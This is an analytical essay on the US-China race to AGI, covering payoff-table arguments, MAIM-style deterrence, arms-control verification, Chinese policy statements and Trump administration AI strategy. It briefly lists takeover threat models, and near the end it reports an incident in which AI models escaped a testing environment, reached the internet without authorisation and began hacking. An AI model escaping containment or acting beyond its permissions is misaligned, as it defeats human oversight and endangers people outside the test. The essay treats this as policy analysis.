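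On this scale, *c* is the extra chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for each side, *c* reaches 1 when racing makes it just one percentage point more likely. People who favour racing therefore have to believe that racing adds very little risk, that losing to the rival would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe, or that the rival will almost certainly race anyway.

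Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways that AI could cause a catastrophe (at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad). An AGI with the wrong goals might take over. A small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a rival might go to war before the AGI was finished. Rapid disruption could bring down one institution after another. People might also gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer controlled their own societies. Technical alignment work directly addresses only the first of these dangers. Because the dangers rest on different assumptions, finding one far-fetched is not a reason to dismiss the others.

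Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to launch them, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States already risk a conflict.

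Sarah Kreps takes an opposing view in the same RAND collection as Fearon's chapter, arguing that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might help monitor arms agreements and make leaders less likely to misjudge each other. But these benefits come from having AGI that works properly and don't depend on getting it quickly.

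A race also affects the safety research that is supposed to keep *c* small. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI companies are partly right to reply that safety research needs the most advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers. But much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a test result is of little use to a developer who can't stop. Laws, treaties and public debate are also slow, and better models do little to speed them up.

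### The authors' own versions of the table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change one of the original numbers at a time as their argument proceeds, rather than subtracting a shared loss. This table gives A's payoffs in each version.

| Version | Both hold back | A races alone | B races alone | Both race | A's best reply if B holds back | A's best reply if B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race |
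| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either | Race |
| Restraint is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |

The paper lowers the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because AGI may not give a decisive advantage. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, since country A does equally well either way if country B holds back. But A still does better by racing if B races, so a nervous government would still race.

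Only the last version gives A a positive reason to hold back. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would reduce the danger further. A should then hold back if B is less than 67% likely to race. Someone who thinks neither deterrence nor cooperation would work has no reason to accept the higher value.

In these tables, the extra danger appears only when both countries race. That assumption may be reasonable if a country racing alone and far ahead would take its time, as Aschenbrenner hoped. I find the shared loss more realistic, because a government can't be sure that no other country is racing, and its own companies are racing one another anyway.

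### Deterrence

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed an alternative to racing. Two months earlier, Schmidt's group had asked for several Manhattan Projects. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the plan, each major power would be ready to sabotage any rival's project to build superintelligence. The sabotage could be covert, an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical attack on data centres. Each government would expect to lose its project if it went ahead, so none would try. The three call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

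Deterrence doesn't require either side to trust the other. It lowers the payoff of 4 that a country hopes to get by racing alone. If the threat of sabotage brings it below 3, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back, even if *c* is zero. The Special Competitive Studies Project had wanted something like one half of this arrangement. It asked the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turned against the United States, while America built its own AGI.

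The main weakness is the last resort, a missile strike, which would be the only option left if a well-protected project survived every cyberattack, perhaps because many AI systems were repairing its software. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack. But they don't rule it out, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If neither country would attack, the threat deters nobody, and if one would, a mistake about what was going on in a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

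Deterrence would also wear off as chips and algorithms improve, because developers will eventually be able to do the same work without one huge data centre, and a rival will have no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence. They think it might buy some time for safety work, but they can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

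### Negotiated limits

They are much more confident about cooperation. Governments could agree not to build AGI for the time being or, more modestly, to require safety tests and watch for dangerous capabilities. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and cheating would need a penalty, such as severe economic sanctions. In the game, inspections give A a better idea of *q*, and sanctions reduce what B can gain by racing alone. Rivals made similar arrangements in the arms agreements of the Cold War.

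Verification is the weak point. Training a frontier model may still require large groups of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor, but inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets. In the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors who count chips would miss it. Penalties are also a problem, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to stop a government that thinks cheating could win it control of the world.

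Some useful steps, such as sharing alignment research, don't need inspectors. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend doing the same with AI safety research, even if other governments don't join in.

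Sharing safety research has a possible drawback because it makes *c* smaller. In the payoff table, if *c* fell below 1 and nothing else changed, racing would again be the best choice whatever the rival did. The race would be safer than before, and the research would probably still be worth sharing, but governments would need some other reason not to race.

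## 2023 to 2026: what China's government says and does about AGI

In the payoff argument for a race to AGI, an American official's best choice depends on how likely China is to race too. China's leaders have often talked about AI since 2023 but have rarely mentioned AGI. Specialists reading the same Chinese documents disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI first or mainly wants to use AI in its economy.

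### A sentence from the Politburo

In late April 2023 the Politburo, a group of 24 of the most senior party, state and military officials, held its quarterly meeting on the economy. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the published summary was the first from any Politburo meeting that promoted general AI. In Heide's translation, the members agreed that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". They also wanted to build an innovation ecosystem and attach importance to preventing risks.

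ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* adds that this was apparently the first time the term had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. The sentences just before the mention of general AI, which ChinaTalk also translates, deal with electric cars, charging stations, energy storage and power grids, so the Politburo seems to have regarded general AI as one more promising industry. The sentence is hard to read as the start of a crash programme, although a government wouldn't announce a secret one in an economic summary.

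Eight weeks earlier, in March 2023, Song-Chun Zhu had gone much further. Zhu runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national body that advises the government. He proposed giving AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. This amounted to proposing a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, twenty months before the American proposal for one. Neither proposal shows what the government that received it intended to do.

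### Words that don't translate cleanly

The Politburo's sentence sounds more or less ambitious depending on the translator. In the *South China Morning Post*, Jiang and Feng wrote that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI", using a weaker verb than Heide but a stronger noun. They also presented the sentence as a sign of worry about AGI's risks, whereas Heide saw growing interest in building it, and the original supports both readings.

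The table lists the Chinese noun and verb from that sentence, along with two other expressions that cause similar trouble.

| Chinese | Possible translations | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | Artificial general intelligence, general AI, general-purpose AI | Whether officials mean AI that matches people at everything, or one system with many uses |
| 重视 | Attach importance to, pay attention to | Whether they are setting a priority or watching a topic |
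| 安全 | Safety, security | Whether they fear accidents and loss of control, or attacks and political trouble |
| 自主可控 | Independent and controllable, autonomously controllable | Whether they are discussing foreign suppliers or the behaviour of AI |

Heide says the right translation of the first term depends on context. When the *Economic Daily*, a state-run newspaper, quoted the Politburo's line, it defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A program with several uses would not necessarily meet this definition, because it must also be autonomous. But the definition includes no comparison with human ability, so a company could claim to have met it long before its system could do most people's jobs.

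The last term in the table, "autonomously controllable", is easier to interpret. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists, the editor explains that it clearly means free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Anyone who thought it meant controlling autonomous AI would mistake a statement about chips for a safety policy.

### Beijing's city plans

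Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI and a plan for an industry partnership. According to Heide's summary of the two documents, the city used "general AI" to mean large models of the kind OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building. Officials wanted more research on reasoning, AI agents, and other possible routes to general AI.

Their main problem was computing power, which they called an "urgent" need. They planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, give the city's large-model teams priority, and use more machines in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Their plans for data included a partnership with nine initial members, a trading platform and a system for paying crowds of people to label examples.

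The city also wanted more work on "intent alignment" and wanted independent non-profit groups to develop tests for models. Regulators would have to assess the security of any model with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning one that could sway public opinion on a large scale.

Heide calls this a clear policy shift towards the methods of Western AI companies. It is the best documentary evidence that part of the Chinese state explicitly wanted general AI. But the means were modest, since the officials were looking for spare capacity in the next province. A city with many AI companies also has commercial reasons to help those companies, whatever national leaders think about AGI.

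### The Politburo studies AI again

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, seven years after the first. Xi chaired it and gave a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI through breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. The summary doesn't mention AGI.

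Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's collection that it also left out generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. The party had invited Zheng Nanning to lecture, and Toner described him as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. The party could easily have found a speaker who worked on large models, so its choice suggests that its leaders were not preparing to race for AGI.

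Xi's speech is also the fullest statement of why China's leaders want AI.

**Growth.** Xi said China had plentiful data, a huge industrial base, many places to apply AI and a large market. He wanted AI to upgrade traditional industries, create new ones and speed up science. Other officials had made the same case. According to CSIS, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested in summer 2023 that ChatGPT would start a "new industrial revolution". CSIS also describes a State Council meeting that stressed using AI in manufacturing.

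**Self-reliance.** Xi told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw this as a direct response to American controls. He thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. American officials had cited China's ambition to lead in AI when they restricted chips. If Triolo is right, those restrictions gave Chinese leaders a better reason to want their own chips.

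**Stability.** Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, but Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, noted that Xi named no particular risk or technology. Chinese rules at the time dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, although some standards bodies and security experts were discussing existential threats. Xi may therefore have meant AI that escapes control, chatbots that help people organise protests, or both.

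**International governance.** Xi called AI a potential "international public good" and promised to help developing countries build their own capabilities. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member, then told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This was a barely disguised complaint about American chip controls, so the organisation serves China's interest in self-reliance as well as its diplomacy.

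None of these reasons requires China to reach AGI first. Self-reliance comes closest, because a government that fears a rival's AGI might want its own, but the remedy Xi described was a domestic supply of chips and software.

### The argument that China puts diffusion first

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the study session that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption and doesn't need to win a race to AGI. Besides Xi's choice of words, she pointed out that after ChatGPT came out, the government worked on market reforms and on making computing power and data available across the country, rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

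That evidence matters more than the speech because it is about how the government used scarce resources. But Loke wrote in spring 2025, and a government can reallocate chips much faster than it can build a chip industry.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and say the rivalry lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They judge only China's public statements and actions. A hidden programme could exist, but it would probably be hard to hide because training a frontier model takes large data centres, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips.

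### The argument that China wants AGI as well

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, thinks Chinese policy pursues both AGI and the spread of AI through the economy, and that the two goals reinforce each other. In his view, AGI breakthroughs would give the state sovereign control of general intelligence, while wider use of AI brings in money and political support. He sees the pursuit of AGI in local initiatives that began in 2020, in a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025, and in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which he says contains "AGI-linked targets" for modernising the country.

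"AGI-linked" is a loose description. A target for the number of factories that use AI could count as AGI-linked because the same models might serve both purposes, but it wouldn't require anyone to build AGI. To make AGI itself a target, a government would have to define what counts as reaching it, and nothing in Johnson's summary suggests that the State Council did so.

Supporters of this view also have evidence about institutions, funding and corporate aims. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as aiming for breakthroughs in core AGI technologies, while Zhu's institute draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. The Project also estimates that the Chinese government has pledged at least twice as much to its chip industry as the American federal government devotes to its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*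 (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective.

The institutes are the strongest of this evidence, since the state backs them and they exist to work on AGI. The spending on chips is much weaker evidence, because China also needs chips for phones, cars and missiles, and began spending on them years before ChatGPT. Alibaba's objective is evidence only of the company's own aims. American companies have the same ambition, and nobody takes this as proof that Washington is running a crash programme.

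In DigiChina's collection, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute suggested a position between the two. She thought Chinese policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. On this view, Beijing would be happy for a Chinese company to build AGI and would look for ways to govern it, but wouldn't sacrifice much to get it sooner. This fits the record better than the idea that China is sprinting towards AGI or that the party has no interest in it. It explains why a city could subsidise large models by name while Xi talked about factories and chips.

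### What would tell a sprint from diffusion

Much of the evidence about whether China is sprinting to AGI doesn't help settle the question, because it would be likely either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official starts with a 25% chance that China is sprinting. She thinks large chip subsidies are 95% likely if it is and 90% likely if it isn't. When she learns about the subsidies, her estimate should rise only to 26%. If she instead learns something that is 20% likely if China is sprinting and 60% likely if it isn't, her estimate should fall from 25% to 10%.

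The table lists some observations of the second, more useful kind.

| What to look at | If China is sprinting | If it puts diffusion first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Its companies buy every good chip they can get | It accepts fewer chips to help domestic makers | Few orders for Nvidia's H200 in late 2026 |
| Domestic computing power | Most goes to one or two laboratories | It spreads across regions and industries | Mostly spread out as of 2025, though Beijing gave large-model teams priority |
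| Openness | Laboratories stop publishing and guard their models | Companies give models away to win users | Still open, and Beijing courts other countries with open models |
| Official targets | A definition of AGI and a date | Numbers for adoption | No AGI target in the summary of the 2025 study session |

The H200 is the most interesting case because China gives up computing power by not buying it. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He had seen a "paucity of orders" while the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry, and he thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would be unlikely to turn down better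 chips to help its own manufacturers catch up in the 2030s.

There are other explanations. Bessent was defending American policy and had a reason to make China look weak. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in overseas data centres, which may have reduced their need to buy chips. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this the same week. Even a government in a hurry might not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

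Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests when he visited Washington in September. That seems odd if China doesn't want the chips, but perhaps Xi wanted better ones than the H200. The weak orders are still moderate evidence against a sprint, and stronger evidence than anything in the speeches.

Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may push China into one, so China's position could also change. American officials should therefore update any estimate of Chinese intentions every few months.

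### Talks with Washington

The Chinese and American governments also began to discuss AI's risks while they competed. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain. By July the governments were planning talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Americans wanted the talks because they feared losing, and predicted that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

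Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, began the talks in New York in the week of Xi's visit. China publicised them at once. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) carried an official account that described the exchanges, which took place during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) describes China's own account of the meeting, in which Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. So Trump was wrong about China's position, or at least its public one.

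CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI. He welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more supporters at the UN than in bilateral talks with the United States, and it can present itself there as the spokesman for countries without frontier models.

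In November Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He called it a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but in Xinhua's English report of the leaders' next meeting, Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence" and only Trump of "super intelligence". Taken literally, the American wording would wrongly suggest that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about machines far cleverer than people.

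That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described it differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described a narrower rule, that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The narrower rule would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement. Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. According to the report, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

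China may have agreed to more than it published, but until both governments publish the same text, it is safer to assume that they share a principle and have not settled what it forbids. The incident channel does not limit what either country can build, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if one country's AI agent attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This would work only if that government were willing to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

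The talks are also weak evidence of whether China is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says Beijing sees such measures as a natural part of the relationship. He adds that it has learned to keep its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Shen expected stability but no big progress.

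## 2025: the Trump administration seeks to win an AI race and plays down AGI

In 2025 American officials often talked about winning an AI race but said very little about AGI. President Trump signed an order in January that made AI dominance national policy, and by the end of the year he had signed two more orders that described AI as a race. In between, Vice President JD Vance gave a speech in Paris, and the White House published a strategy called "Winning the Race". The term AGI does not appear in the three orders or the strategy.

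The previous winter, a congressional commission and Eric Schmidt's group had argued for a race because they thought AGI would be decisive. The White House also wanted to win an AI race, but it had a different goal, and some of its advisers thought AGI was the wrong thing to worry about.

### The reasons officials gave

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The aims he gave were national security, a more competitive economy and human flourishing. He called some existing policies barriers to innovation, told agencies to find and undo anything from Biden's order that obstructed the new policy, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. He gave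 no example of a barrier, and Biden's order had never required companies to get permission to train or release a model.

Vance (2025) made a fuller argument on 11 February in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said start-ups would suffer most, as he thought they had under European privacy law. He also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the incumbent.

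That question is worth asking about any rule, but the answer doesn't settle whether the rule is needed, because a rule can both help a large company and protect the public. The point also fits Biden's order poorly, because the reporting threshold was so high that it would have applied to the biggest developers and hardly any start-ups.

Vance promised that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make American workers more productive. This is hard to reconcile with AGI as most people define it, since a machine that can do everything a person can do could at least compete for that person's job. He may have thought AGI was far off, or he may not have wanted to frighten workers.

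In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. It contains most of the administration's reasoning about what winning the AI race means.

In November, Trump compared a new AI programme to the Manhattan Project, almost exactly a year after the US-China commission had asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Trump's programme was instead meant to help scientists solve problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and chips. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he told the Department of Energy to build a platform for this work, combining federal datasets, supercomputers, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The energy secretary had 60 days to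 list at least 20 problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

All of this would be worth trying even if AI never got much better than it was in 2025. It was also cheaper than the comparison suggests, because Trump made the work "subject to available appropriations", and an order can't appropriate money. Nine days before the list of problems was due, Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, nevertheless told a House subcommittee that the president had mobilised the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo programme.

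The last of the orders, in December, opposed state AI laws. Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free to innovate to win. The White House gave three objections to state regulation of AI: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states make companies build ideological bias into their models; and some try to regulate beyond their borders. Only the first has much to do with how fast companies can innovate. The difficulty of complying with fifty sets of rules is a real problem, but it is an argument for a single national rule, and Trump acted against the state laws before one existed.

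Trump also went further than his own strategy. In July the White House had said that it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. In December he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. He told the advisers drafting a national framework to leave certain state laws alone. These included laws on child safety and on how states buy and use AI, but not laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

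### What the winner would get

The Action Plan opens by saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". (The government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military".) Ecosystem here means American chips, data centres, models and applications, together with the people and governments who use them.

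Kratsios explained the idea a week later, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). During Trump's first term he had travelled the world trying to persuade ministers to remove telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Many refused, because the United States had no convenient package to offer instead. He thought the same problem would be more serious with AI. Governments would feed tax records, health records and even campsite applications into AI models, and he didn't want those models to come from an adversary. He therefore wanted the United States to sell complete packages, from chips to applications, and help foreign buyers finance them.

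This argument doesn't depend on AGI, so an administration can want very badly to win and still say nothing about AGI. The argument requires only that AI will be useful to governments and companies and that customers will find it hard to change supplier. As in the 2017 Chinese plan, the prize is mostly economic share, with military adoption second, and doesn't include being first to reach some decisive capability.

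The language of a race is harder to defend. The White House wrote that America had to win "just like we won the space race", a comparison that the National Security Commission on AI had rejected in 2021. Only one country can be first to land people on the moon, but the size of an AI ecosystem changes every year and the plan contains no measure of it, so nobody could tell when the United States had won or lost.

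The largest ecosystem also may not set the standards. It plausibly would for chips, because programmers write software for the chips that most people have, which gives more people a reason to buy them, but models are easier to switch. Sacks himself wrote that open models, which anyone can download, offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and that China had "gone all-in" on them. If he is right, American companies could have the best models and still lose many customers on price. The White House seems to have recognized this, because it called for leading American open models and said they had "geostrategic value".

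The goal of the race also affects which chips to sell to China. Officials who expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would want to keep every good chip out of Chinese hands, while those who wanted the world to run on American technology would see each refused sale as handing a customer to a Chinese chipmaker. The administration did some of each. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that it was letting Nvidia's H20 chip go to China while promising stricter enforcement of export controls. Kratsios replied that the highest-end chips still had to stay out of China to preserve America's lead. This is roughly what one would expect from officials who put market share first but wanted some protection in case raw capability turned out to matter more.

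The Action Plan left out the term AGI but included precautions for very powerful AI. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. It admitted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also asked for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities" AI might have in future.

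### Sacks's argument that there would be no sudden take-off

Sacks made the fullest case for discounting AGI in a social media post on 9 August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in full, with approval, in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). In 2016 the White House had argued that AGI was decades away. Sacks instead made an argument about the path AI was taking, without giving a date.

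He said the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, so in his view no single company would end up with all the power.

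He added that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own goals. He said people had to give a model context, prompt it heavily, check its output and repeat the process several times to get anything of business value, so he considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

This was a mostly fair description of August 2025. Its implications for the future depend on what the period before a take-off would look like. The account of the 2017 plans included a simple model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, when growth is *t* years from becoming infinite, the leader is (*t* + 0.25)/*t* times as capable as a company three months behind.

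| Time left on the leader's path | The leader's capability compared with a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.05 times |
| 2 years | 1.13 times |
| 1 year | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |

Even if a take-off were coming, the top companies would look evenly matched until the last year or so before it. Their similar scores in 2025 were good evidence that no take-off had started, but weak evidence against one in 2027 or 2030. *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off story of the time, set it in 2027.

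Companies kept overtaking each other, which is somewhat better evidence for Sacks, because in this model a follower never catches up. But followers can overtake while money, chips and human ideas still matter more than help from a company's own AI, as they surely did in 2025. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies when the investment boom ended.

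He welcomed competition for a political reason. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control, and he thought several strong companies would make this harder. He is probably right, but having several companies is less reassuring if the worry is an accident. If each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. The other four might help to contain the damage, but they would also have been pushing the first one to hurry.

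Sacks's argument also creates a problem for the president's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. If five American companies can keep catching up with each other, a Chinese company can probably stay close behind them. In his testimony, Kratsios said that the comfortable American lead of 2020 had begun to narrow significantly by 2024. When everyone's models are about equally good, a country has to stay ahead through chips, electricity and customers, which the Action Plan is largely about. Seeking to win an AI race and playing down AGI are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Without a take-off, there is no reason to organise policy around AGI, and market share becomes the obvious thing to compete for.

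*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). Rich donors do fund work on AI risk, and it is reasonable to want to know who they are. But their funding is not evidence of whether the risks are real, just as OpenAI's need for investors doesn't show that AGI is a fantasy. Sacks had left his post by June 2026, when Fortune called him the "former AI czar".

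### Whether AGI is too vague to guide policy

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, supported the omission on the grounds that AGI has no clear definition. Its July 2025 article also blamed AI companies, whose announcements make AGI seem imminent. People then worry about their jobs and teachers rush to bring AI into the classroom, which the article said results in "more users, more data, and more revenue for the labs". On this view, a government that plans around AGI is relying on the companies' marketing.

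Vagueness is a serious defect in a law, but a government can prepare for something without defining it precisely. Health departments, for example, plan for pandemics without agreeing on how many cases make one. The Trump administration built its whole strategy on "global AI dominance" and "the largest AI ecosystem", which are no clearer than AGI.

An incident in 2026 suggests that rules for particular uses of AI, the usual alternative, can miss a serious danger. Two other researchers at CNAS, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, write that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that AI models had escaped from an isolated testing environment, got onto the internet without authorisation and begun hacking. Nobody had yet used the models for anything that a rule for hospitals or banks would have covered. The two researchers called it a warning shot that Washington must not ignore. It shows that officials need to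 look at what a general system can do before anyone deploys it, though not that they need the term AGI. The frontier testing in the Action Plan was a start on this.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), set out the most developed alternative to planning for AGI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that will not become something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They offer this view of AI as a description of the present, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

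The prediction depends on how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages. Somebody invents a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals try the products, and finally people and organisations change how they work to make good use of them. Each stage has its own timescale, and a model that does well on tests is still far from a product that people find useful. Faster invention therefore doesn't mean that people and organisations will change how they work equally fast.

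It follows that AGI would not change everything at once, even if someone built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2025 post *AGI is not a milestone* is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", according to the outline that Stephens quotes in a post with the same title. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient enough to absorb a shock whose exact form nobody predicted.

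The Trump administration agreed with part of this. The White House's Action Plan said that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, rather than the supply of models. It gave health care as an example, and blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The last of these is a little awkward for an administration that mostly treated rules as the obstacle, since a hospital may hesitate to buy AI because nobody has told it what counts as safe.

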